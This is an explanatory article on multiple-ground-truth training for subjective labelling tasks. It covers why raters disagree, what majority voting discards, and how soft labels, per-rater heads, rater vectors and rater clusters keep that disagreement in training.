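# Multiple-Ground-Truth Training for Subjective Labels

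## Why do raters disagree, and what does a majority vote discard?

Much of machine learning depends on examples that people have labelled. To build a filter for offensive messages, a company pays people to mark each of several thousand messages as offensive or not, then trains a program on the results to label new ones. These people are called raters (or annotators, in many papers). Usually several raters see the same item, and the developers combine their answers into one label before training. That label is called "ground truth", which Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) define as the labels that developers assume to be correct when they train and evaluate a model.

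Assuming that there is one correct answer is harmless for some questions. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, gives the examples of whether an image contains a bird and what the capital of Italy is. But careful people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and they stand by their answers. They also disagree about sentiment, hate speech and which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers call such tasks subjective. Multiple-ground-truth (Multi-GT) training is a family of methods for these tasks that treats several raters' labels for the same item as valid targets. The usual practice, Single-GT training, uses one combined label per item. The name Multi-GT comes from a 2024 study by Anand and colleagues, but the methods are older.

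### What a model does with a label

A classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each possible label, say 0.8 for "offensive" and 0.2 for "not offensive". These output probabilities sum to 1, and the label with the highest one is the prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower a penalty, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for an item with recorded label y is

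loss = −log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.6 costs 0.51 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The loss falls to zero only when p(y) reaches 1. If each item carries a single label, a more certain prediction of that label always lowers the loss, however divided the raters were. One pass through all the training items is an epoch, and training normally runs for several.

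*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives an example in which 62 of 100 raters say that one sentence follows from another, 25 say it is neutral towards the other, and 13 say it contradicts the other. After a majority vote, the model trains only on the answer "follows", as it would if all 100 raters had chosen it.

Researchers often evaluate classifiers with an F1 score because accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. If 10 messages in 100 are offensive, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate but catches none of them. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the program flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A program that flags 12 messages and catches 6 of the 10 has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of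 about 0.55. In many studies, "offensive" means that most raters labeled the message offensive, so a model can have a high F1 while predicting some raters' labels badly.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus* and trace disagreement to the text, the task and the rater.

Raters may disagree because a text is ambiguous or lacks context. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked raters to name the relation between two marked terms in medical sentences. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every rater chose "treats". Raters split on another sentence, which said that when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it outright.

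Task design also matters. Fine-grained scales produce more disagreement than yes-or-no questions, and tired raters answer differently from fresh ones. Detailed instructions can suppress disagreement without improving the labels. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that treated geographic relations as fixed. Raters had to mark a woman as located in the capital even though the sentence said she had come somewhere else to get away from it.

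Raters' moral values, politics and experience also shape their answers, as do carelessness and the wish to finish quickly for the money. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes earlier research on tweets about gangs, in which raters from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students. Such raters are scarce on the platforms where most labelling happens, so a majority vote there would usually discard their labels. A rater's background has more influence on the answer when the text is ambiguous.

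Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic from random variation. A slip of attention is random, and the same rater would probably not repeat it. A low threshold for offence is systematic: it recurs from item to item, so a model can learn it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction into a formula. The label that rater i believes to be right for item j is

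μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where μ_j is the shared reading of the item and δ_ij is the rater's own stable departure from it. The label that the rater actually writes down also depends on the difficulty of the item, on the rater's habits and on momentary noise. Two raters who set different thresholds for offence differ in δ. If both think sarcasm offensive and one of them regularly fails to notice it, they agree on the truth and differ in a habit. A single label from each rater looks the same in both cases, and some raters contradict themselves when they see an item again, which complicates the matter further. Single-GT training sidesteps the problem by setting δ to zero for everyone, so that whatever divides the raters counts as error.

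### One phrase and ten raters

The simplest way to choose a single label is by majority vote. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues noticed that this can produce inconsistent labels even when every rater is perfectly consistent, because different raters see different items. This is a practical concern in the hate-speech dataset they used, where about three of the 18 raters labeled each post.

Suppose six raters in a pool of ten always find a certain phrase offensive and the other four never do. The phrase appears in many sentences, each labeled by a majority vote of three raters drawn at random, and nothing else in the sentences affects their answers. Of the 120 possible panels, 20 have three members from the six and 60 have two, so 80 panels label the sentence "offensive" and 40 label it "not offensive". On average, one sentence in three is therefore labeled "not offensive", although no rater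 changed their mind. Two sentences with independently drawn panels receive different labels 44% of the time. A model trained on these labels gets contradictory targets for the same phrase, and nothing in the text explains the contradiction.

The obvious remedy is to hire more raters per sentence. It does cure the inconsistency, at a price:

| Raters per sentence | Chance that the majority label is "offensive" |
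|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 9 or 10 | 100% |

The raters split 60 to 40 in every row. As panels grow, the majority labels move further from that split, and once all ten raters vote, the labels no longer reflect the four dissenters' view. Small panels therefore make a stable difference between people look like noise, and large panels erase it. The raw judgements, meaning the separate labels before any vote, stay at 60 to 40 over many sentences whatever the panel size. If the developers keep the raters' identities, they can also see that the same four people dissent each time.

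### Weighing raters instead of counting them

A vote counts every rater equally, although some are better at the task than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records. Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. It describes the observed labels using the prevalence of each true label and the probability that each rater gives each answer for each true label.

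Neither the true labels nor the raters' tables are known at first, so the fitting procedure, called EM, alternates between estimating the two. It starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate each rater's table. It then uses the tables to recompute the probability of each true label, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. For any one item, the probability of a true label is proportional to its prevalence multiplied by the chance of each answer the raters gave if that label were true.

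Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case with two categories and three raters, in which the tables are already in hand:

| | If the truth is 1 | If the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First rater answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second rater answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third rater answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |
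| Probability | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Two of the three raters chose category 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11. This is because category 1 is rare, those two raters often answer 1 when the truth is 2, and the third rarely answers 2 when the truth is 1. When a right answer exists, weighing the votes this way is clearly better than taking a majority vote.

Assuming one hidden truth is sound when the answer to a question does not depend on who is asking and raters depart from it by mistake. Chew and colleagues name object recognition and reading handwritten digits as plausible cases, and toxicity and sentiment as doubtful ones. They propose testing the assumption by checking whether disagreement follows items or raters. A single truth is defensible if some items are hard for everyone and raters otherwise behave alike, but not if disagreement follows particular raters, or pairs of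 raters who keep endorsing each other's reasoning. When raters judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs, departures from the consensus label varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30). The between-rater figure is very uncertain because only four raters took part.

A Dawid-Skene model fitted to the ten raters above would most likely treat the four dissenters as people who fail to notice offence. Kohli found something similar in two datasets of content rated safe or unsafe, with at least 58 raters per item. Although the raters were often divided, the model gave one label a probability above 99% on 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. This happened because the model estimated that raters recognise a truly safe item only 50 to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing, and an unsafe one 78 to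 83% of the time. Kohli concedes that the comparison uses the raw vote shares as its reference, so anyone who believes each item has a hidden right answer can reply that the model worked as intended. The results indicate how much real disagreement the model would erase if there were no such answer, but they can't establish that there is none.

A simulation can go further because its designers know every rater's opinion. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) created 150 artificial raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and gave each of 500 items five labels. They varied the share of items on which the two groups held opposite opinions from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and three related models kept recovering the larger group's opinion but missed more and more of the smaller group's. One of the three related models also judged individual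 raters poorly. Its estimates of their competence correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed each group its own truth. A developer who relied on such estimates could mistake good raters for bad ones. The simulated groups are unrealistically uniform, since every member shares the group's opinion and departs from it only by labelling at random.

### Who loses the vote

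A majority vote would do little harm if the outvoted raters were a different random few on each item, because every rater would be outvoted about equally often. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, checked this on eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets, which covered hate speech (18 raters), sentiment (1,481 raters) and six emotions (82 raters). They computed Cohen's kappa between each rater's labels and the majority labels for the same items. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

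For joy, the majority labels matched most raters about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment more than 450 raters had similarly low agreement with the majority. Each rater's own vote helped to form the majority label, making up roughly one vote in four in the sentiment data, so these figures if anything overstate agreement. Some of the low agreement must come from careless work, as Prabhakaran and colleagues accept, but kappa alone does not show how much.

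In the sentiment data, they also found that white raters had a significantly higher average kappa than Black raters (0.42 versus 0.37, p = 0.03). They found no significant difference between men and women, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.26, five times the gap. A rater's race is therefore almost no help in predicting how often that rater is outvoted.

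Raters' beliefs predict their labels better than demographic categories do, at least for toxicity. In the first of two US studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people each rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords, with no overlap between the categories. Participants filled in questionnaires on their attitudes, including an established scale of racist beliefs. The higher they scored on that scale, the less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51) they found the anti-Black posts. More conservative participants also tended to find those posts less racist (−0.44) and less offensive (−0.37). Race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants at 3.59, and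 their ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

The second study resembled ordinary labelling work, with 173 raters and 571 posts. Six raters judged each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. The association with racist beliefs was weaker but still present. Conservative raters also judged posts in African American English to be more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to judge this dialect more harshly than Black raters, but they did not find that in either study.

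Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals towards anti-Black posts and stricter towards swearing and African American English. Because the difference reverses with the content, no single correction for "strict" or "lenient" raters can remove it. The make-up of the rater pool therefore affects the majority label, and the first study's pool was 85% white and 59% liberal.

Sap and colleagues looked for signs of this in Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056), and they describe the analysis as a pilot.

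Researchers have more recently warned against reading too much into group averages. Xu and Jurgens point out that demographic attributes do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, and that a group's average does not determine how any one member will answer. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) collected 28,775 judgements from 543 British and American raters, who marked social media comments for qualities such as support, conflict and fun. The platform a comment came from predicted the labels most strongly, while gender, age and education had modest effects. Part of the platform effect must come from differences between the comments on each site. Grouping raters by nationality or gender did not reliably increase agreement. For example, British raters agreed with each other more than the whole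 pool did on whether Reddit comments conveyed esteem (a kappa of 0.74 against 0.68), while American raters agreed less (0.62).

Outvoted raters are neither a random set nor a single demographic group, so a developer who wants to know whose judgements a majority vote removes has to look at individual raters' records.

### From removing disagreement to keeping it

Dataset builders long took disagreement as a sign of bad instructions or bad raters. Aroyo and Welty criticised this view early and forcefully, using evidence from medicine, where one might expect a right answer. Their medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and over the whole task the experts were no more accurate than lay raters (0.79 against 0.81). The spread of answers to a sentence stabilised at 15 to 20 raters, far more than most collections pay for. But after setting aside unclear sentences, Aroyo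 and Welty classed raters who consistently disagreed with nearly everyone else as low quality. Their philosophical conclusion, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, goes well beyond these results, because a sentence about typhus can be ambiguous even when the facts about treating typhus are not.

Plank made a more modest case and named the phenomenon "human label variation", a term still in use. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all be valid, and she keeps the word "error" for slips such as lapses of attention. She also criticises deleting items on which raters did not all agree, since this wastes data and can make models worse. Her sharpest criticism is that most papers proposing new ways of learning from raw judgements still scored the results against a single label per item, so they could not show whether the model had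 learned the variation. The reliance on single labels has persisted. Kapania and colleagues still described a "consensus trap" in their 2026 review of research from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025.

Plank, and separately Prabhakaran and colleagues, asked dataset builders to publish the raw judgements. The published data limits which training methods others can use. If builders publish only the majority label, Single-GT training is the only option. If they publish the share of raters who chose each label, those shares can be used as training targets, called soft labels. Training a rater-specific model, which predicts a given person's answer, also requires a record of which rater gave which answer.

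## How does a model learn from several ground truths?

Multi-GT methods differ most in whether they use information about who gave each label. A model can learn how raters divide on an item without this information, for instance 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive", but a developer needs it to train a rater-specific model.

### Learning how raters divide

The simplest method, repeated labelling, trains on every label instead of taking a vote. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024), in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, describe it as treating several annotations of the same text as separate labelled examples. If three of five raters call a message offensive, the training data contains five copies of the message, three labelled "offensive" and two labelled "not offensive". No prediction can match all five copies, but one prediction minimises their total loss.

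Let n be the number of raters, n_k the number who chose label k, and s_k = n_k / n their share. The cross-entropy loss summed over the raters is

−Σ_i log p(y_i) = −Σ_k n_k log p(k) = n × [−Σ_k s_k log p(k)].

The first step groups identical labels, and the second factors out n. The expression in square brackets is the cross-entropy between the raters' shares and the model's prediction. Training on soft labels uses the same loss, so for a single item the two methods have the same best prediction.

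If three of five raters choose "offensive" and two do not, the average loss per rater is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "offensive". Its slope, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.6, where the loss is lowest. With more than two labels, the loss is also lowest when each predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose that label.

| Predicted probability of "offensive" | Loss on the majority label | Mean loss over the five raters |
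|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Single-GT training rewards the model for moving down the table, while Multi-GT training penalises it heavily for going past 0.6. That value is the optimum for a single item considered alone. Because a model uses the same weights for every item, it may settle on a different value.

The factor n matters only if some items have more raters than others. Repeated labelling then gives an item with ten raters twice the weight of an item with five, whereas soft-label training usually weights all items equally.

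Small panels distort training on rater shares less than training on majority votes. In the earlier example, a phrase splits ten raters 60 to 40. The share who object varies from one panel of three to the next but averages 60% over many sentences, so a model trained on these shares should settle near 0.6 for the phrase. Majority labels would push it towards 0.67.

### Does training on the spread help?

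Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, made an early case for training image classifiers on soft labels. Their dataset, CIFAR10H, contains 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny photographs, about 51 for each. They argue that a single label is the ideal target only if nobody would choose a different one. To test this, they trained eight kinds of image classifier on either the share of raters who chose each label or the usual single labels.

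On 50,000 other photographs from the same source, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On photographs of less familiar things, such as zebras that the classifier should call horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Loss fell more, by 29% and 38% respectively. Models trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. These photographs have right answers, and people disagree about them mostly because they are hard to make out, so the results are weaker evidence about questions of opinion.

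Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) extended the finding to other tasks in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*. Uma and colleagues (2021) then qualified it in *Learning from Disagreement*, which compared many training methods. Soft labels beat both majority labels and expert "gold" labels when each item had many judgements from good raters. In datasets without those advantages, combining gold and soft labels generally gave the best results, at least when the researchers scored models against a single right answer.

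Collecting more judgements can also correct a wrong label, which would help even a model trained only on the corrected label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates this effect from the benefit of training on the full spread of judgements. On a set of ambiguous images, switching from the corrected majority label to the full soft label added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy for every model tested. The benefit was smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, where the original labels were already reliable. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) shows model outputs for individual items from three datasets. On contested items, soft-label models reproduced the spread of human labels, while models trained on single labels put almost all the probability on one answer. These few chosen examples are weak evidence by themselves, but they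 are consistent with what the loss function rewards.

### One vote at a time

Soft labels and repeated labelling share an optimum, but training approaches it in different ways. A soft label presents all of an item's votes at once, while repeated labelling presents copies of the item that each pull the model towards one rater's answer. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) examines whether this difference matters. One of its methods draws one vote at random for each item at the start of every epoch. Another, called multipass, cycles through the item's actual votes, one per epoch, which resembles repeated labelling without enlarging the dataset.

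Training on a randomly drawn rater's label provably has the same expected loss as soft-label training and differs only in the noise it adds. The noise increases the average squared size of the correction to the model's scores by 1 − Σ_k s_k², where s_k is the share of raters who chose label k. This increase is zero if the raters were unanimous and 0.48 for a 3-2 split, so only items on which raters disagreed add noise.

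Tests on CIFAR10H measured cross-entropy against the full human distribution, where lower is better. With about 50 votes per image, random drawing scored 0.505 and soft labels 0.510, a difference well within chance. Majority labels scored 0.728. With only ten votes per image, multipass scored 0.537 and soft labels 0.579. Training on individual votes did better in all 12 comparisons with reduced numbers of votes. The evidence for each comparison is thin, because each setting had only five runs and none of the differences could survive a correction for multiple tests.

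One plausible reason for the advantage is that ten votes are a poor estimate of what everyone would say, and the noise keeps the model from fitting that estimate too closely. The gains were indeed larger for images whose reduced votes misrepresented the full distribution, but the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16).

In one further test, drawing a vote and keeping it for 50 epochs raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669, which removed most of the benefit over majority labels. In another, giving each image the vote distribution of some other image reduced accuracy to 12%, close to guessing among ten categories. A model therefore benefits from uncertainty in the labels only when the spread of votes belongs to the item being labeled.

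### Using soft labels alongside a trusted label

Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, trained a network to predict soft labels as a side task. One output predicts the correct label and another predicts the share of raters who chose each label, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. They do not evaluate the second output, which serves only to improve the first.

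For the second output, they compared cross-entropy with two versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With P for the raters' shares and Q for the prediction, these are

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) and D(Q‖P) = Σ Q log(Q/P).

D(P‖Q) is large when the model gives almost no probability to a label that some raters chose, so minimising it favours broad predictions. D(Q‖P) is large when the model puts probability on labels that hardly anyone chose, so minimising it favours narrow predictions. Cross-entropy equals D(P‖Q) plus a constant, so the same predictions minimise both.

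The side task raised accuracy at assigning parts of speech to words in tweets from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, depending on the loss. D(Q‖P) raised accuracy at deciding whether a stem belongs to a word from 73.6% to 77.1%, and F1 from 57.6 to 58.4. The other two losses also raised accuracy on stems but lowered F1 to about 56. The raters' votes might have helped only by adding information that the correct labels lacked. To check this, Fornaciari and colleagues replaced the correct labels in training with the raters' majority labels, and the side task still raised accuracy on both problems. F1 improved for parts of speech but fell for stems. The side task helped, but the benefit was smaller and less uniform than their claim of significant improvement across tasks suggests.

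Keeping the raw judgements sometimes makes predictions worse. Kurniawan and colleagues used descriptions of legal problems in which about five lawyers per description had highlighted the passages that supported a given area of law. With BERT, an older text model, training on majority-voted passages gave an F1 of 18.2 for finding the exact passages, against 11.8 for repeated labelling. That comparison favours majority voting because the reference passages also came from a vote. But majority voting still led, 23.3 to 19.9, when they compared each prediction with the highlights of whichever lawyer matched it best. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gap nearly closed (19.0 to 18.2). They did not establish the reason.

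All of these methods lose information about which raters disagreed. If a second phrase also splits the ten raters 60 to 40, but with different people in the majority, a soft-label model should predict about 0.6 for both phrases. Its output doesn't show that the dissenters have changed.

### One model or one head per rater

A text model such as BERT has an encoder, which turns a message into a vector, or list of numbers (768 in the version discussed here). A small final layer, called a head, converts this vector into label probabilities. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three ways of building rater-specific models from these parts.

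The most direct way is to train a separate model for each rater, using only that rater's labels. The "multi-label" design instead has one encoder for everyone, followed by a single layer with one output per rater. The "multi-task" design also shares the encoder but gives each rater a separate head. In both shared designs, the loss for a text covers only the raters who labelled it, so each label adjusts the shared encoder and its own rater's output or head. When a single answer is needed, the program predicts every rater's label and takes the majority.

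They tested the designs on the Gab Hate Corpus, the hate-speech dataset with 18 raters, who labelled about 4,800 posts each on average:

| Training method | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 57.3 | not measured | 20.5 |
| Separate model per rater | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

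Separate models did worst on majority labels and took about seven times as long to train. Each learns about hate speech from only one rater's labels, and some raters contributed far fewer than others. Heads avoid this shortage of data because their shared encoder learns from all 86,529 labels.

The heads predicted the majority label better than a model trained only on that label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attribute this to changing panels of annotators, which made the majority votes inconsistent. The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. The two models gave different answers on 1,945 posts, and in 58% of these the majority-label model had wrongly flagged a post that the heads correctly passed. Many of those posts contained slurs or names of social groups. The heads also beat the multi-label design by 2.6 points, which is harder to explain. With only two possible labels,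 the two designs as described can represent the same predictions, so the gap must come from some detail of training.

Results were mixed on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 raters marked for emotions. Heads did better than majority-label training for joy and sadness but worse for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Twenty-nine of the raters had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and the emotions are rare. On average, raters marked fear in only 1.6% of posts. Some heads had no positive examples. After the researchers dropped those 29 raters, heads did better for four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. The spread of the heads' predictions is also useful because it tracks disagreement among the raters.

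The heads predicted individuals' labels with an F1 of 63.2, but the table has a blank cell where the baseline for that figure should be. A model that predicts the majority answer for every rater might score almost as well, because most raters agree with the majority most of the time.

### A vector for each rater

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, made that comparison and proposed a method for sparse raters, who have labelled few items. Their method, AART, has one head for everyone and learns a vector for each rater. The program adds the rater's vector f(a) to the text's vector e(x) and passes the sum to the shared head. Training minimises

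loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ_j ‖f(a_j)‖ + α Σ_{j,j′} contrastive loss(j, j′).

The cross-entropy term rewards correct predictions of each rater's label. The second term penalises long vectors, so a rater stays near zero, and hence near a common default, unless the labels give a reason to move. The third term uses pairs of raters who judged the same text. It draws their vectors together if they gave the same label and pushes them apart if they did not. For raters j and j′ who agreed, it is

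−log [ exp(−d(j, j′)/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d(j, k)/τ) ],

where d is the squared distance between two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over j′ and all the raters who disagreed with j. Suppose τ is 1 and j has one agreeing and one disagreeing partner. If both are at a squared distance of 1, the loss is 0.69. If the disagreeing partner moves out to 4, it falls to 0.05.

Mokhberian and colleagues scored predictions of individual labels in two ways. The per-rater score is the average of each rater's F1, so all raters count equally. The pooled score is a single F1 over all labels, which gives more weight to raters who labeled more items.

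| Dataset | Score | Majority labels only | Multi-task heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (819 raters, 60 labels each on average) | per rater | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony (74 raters, 192 labels each) | per rater | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets (334 raters, 35 labels each) | per rater | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
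| | pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

On the per-rater score, heads did worse on all three datasets than a model that predicts the same label for every rater, while AART did better. AART's lead on irony is only about one point, similar to the variation between runs. All the methods predicted the majority label about equally well, so the advantage heads had on the Gab Hate Corpus did not clearly carry over to these datasets.

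The heads performed poorly mainly because many had too few labels to learn from. A head that chooses between two labels has more than 1,500 parameters to train. Raters on the Gab Hate Corpus supplied thousands of labels each, but raters on the offensive-tweet data, where the heads fell furthest behind, supplied 60 on average, and many supplied far fewer.

Scarcity does not fully explain the gap between the two scores, however. The irony raters all labelled similar numbers of items, yet heads beat the majority-label model by more than six points on the pooled score and lost on the per-rater score. Part of the gap may come from how the scores are calculated. Both use macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each label. If one rater calls 90% of texts ironic and another calls 10% ironic, a model that always predicts each rater's more common label would get a pooled macro F1 of 0.90. Its per-rater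 score would be only 0.47, because it never predicts either rater's rarer label. Heads with little data may mostly learn which label their rater uses more often.

### How much can a rater's settings express?

AART needs few labels because, in effect, it learns very little about each rater. If the shared head is a single linear layer with weights W and constants b, as the description suggests, then its scores for the labels are

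W(e(x) + f(a)) + b = We(x) + b + Wf(a).

Only the last term depends on the rater, and it shifts each label's score by the same amount whatever the text says. It can therefore make a rater stricter or more lenient overall, but it cannot represent a difference that reverses with the content, like the one Sap and colleagues found between conservative and liberal raters.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) tested how much such a restriction loses. The study used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained raters had marked for five moral themes, such as care and fairness. For each theme, a tweet could express the virtue, the opposing vice or neither. Raters labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average, so data was plentiful. The researchers compared three versions of BERT. The first ignored who the rater was, the second added three constants per rater (one for each answer),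 and the third gave each rater a full set of weights on a 256-number summary of the text.

The average macro F1 on the raw judgements was 62.6 without identities, 66.8 with the constants and 72.8 with the full weights. When raters have given thousands of labels, letting their differences depend on the text improves the predictions. The constants seem mostly to capture how often a rater uses each answer, since replacing them with label frequencies gave comparable results. The gains from full weights were largest for authority and purity, at about 14 and 17 points. Raters agreed least on these two themes and on loyalty.

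### Polling the raters in memory

A rater-specific model can also predict the spread of labels, by predicting each rater's answer and counting how many raters give each label. *Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model called DisCo that does this. The paper defines an item's ground truth as the distribution of labels that a whole population of raters would give, and treats the recorded labels as a small sample of it.

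DisCo takes a text and a rater's identity number as input. It converts each into a vector, joins the two and passes them through further layers, so a rater's effect can vary with the text. It then predicts three distributions:

- the label that this rater gives this text;
- the labels that all raters gave this text;
- the labels that this rater gives across all texts.

When the model is used, only its prediction of the rater's own label is needed. The other two predictions are meant to help when labels are scarce, because they give the model information about the text's other raters and the rater's other labels. For a new text, the program runs the model once for every rater in its memory. It then averages the predictions to get a distribution or, if a single answer is needed, takes the most common predicted label.

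Weerasooriya and colleagues evaluated DisCo by KL divergence from the raters' actual distribution, where lower is better. The strongest competitor used no information about raters and pooled the labels of similar items. DisCo did much better on a dataset about whether posts were meant to offend (0.55 against 0.99) and on one of images (0.21 against 1.64). It did worse on GoEmotions (1.09 against 0.71) and on film reviews (1.39 against 0.59). The two were close on three sets of questions about tweets on jobs. On two of the job questions, DisCo matched the distribution better without the two additional predictions.

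DisCo also had the highest F1 on every dataset, often by a wide margin, but some of its competitors' scores are hard to reconcile with each other. One competitor had 94% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.02 on GoEmotions, although no single emotion dominates that dataset.

Polling everyone assumes that the model can predict how each rater would judge any text, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that this can fail. Their version with full weights was the best at predicting individuals, but when they averaged the predictions for all 23 raters to get one answer per tweet, it did substantially worse than a model trained on combined labels. The raters had worked in separate groups on different topics, so the average included guesses about how people would judge topics they had never labelled.

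### Grouping raters who agree

Another response to scarce labels is to model groups of raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, May 2026) forms the groups from agreement alone, without demographic information. For each pair of raters, it computes Cohen's kappa on the items both labelled and uses 1 minus kappa as the distance between them. The k-means algorithm then divides the raters into a fixed number of clusters, usually three. Within each cluster, a majority vote gives each item one label, and another rater breaks any ties. The model then has one head per cluster instead of one per rater.

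The study used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In most of them the same few people labelled everything, so there was nothing to group. The comparison between clusters and individual raters uses 15 datasets, scored by macro F1 on majority labels. Clusters beat individual raters on 11 and lost on four, both with multi-task heads and with separate models. With heads, the median gain was two points, but a few gains were very large. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, F1 rose from 25.1 with a head for each of the 11 raters to 62.5 with three clusters. One of those raters had labelled 46% of the texts and another only 4%.

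The largest gains need some caution because they are over models that had hardly learned the task. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, 55% of texts are negative, and a program that always answered "negative" would get a macro F1 of about 24. Majority-label training scored 23.5 and individual heads 25.1. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, always answering "neutral" would give 26.5, the same score as majority-label training. Clustering may have helped by making training more stable, which is useful, but these cases provide little evidence about whether the clusters captured different perspectives.

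Clustering also brings back majority voting within each cluster. A rater who often disagrees with everyone is still placed in a cluster, where the other members can outvote them. Scoring against the majority label cannot show when this happens.

### What each method needs

Xu and Jurgens organise these designs by how much they share between raters. Separate models share nothing, while heads, rater vectors and similar designs share most of the model and keep a small part for each person. They find that this partial sharing has been the most successful. The results above suggest that the size of each person's part should depend on how many labels that person has given. Thousands of labels can support a full head, but a few dozen can support little more than an estimate of the person's general tendency.

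| Method | Data needed | What happens with a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labelling | Every label, without identities | Predicts the same spread for everyone |
| Soft labels | Shares of raters per label | Predicts the same spread for everyone |
| Separate models | Identities and many labels per rater | Needs a new model |
| One head per rater | Identities and many labels per rater | Needs a new head, trained on that rater's labels |
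| AART | Identities; some items with several raters | Needs a new vector, which fewer labels can set |
| DisCo | Identities and the spread of labels per item | Can predict the known raters' spread, but needs training to add the newcomer |
| Rater clusters | Identities and items that pairs of raters share | Can join a cluster after labelling enough shared items |

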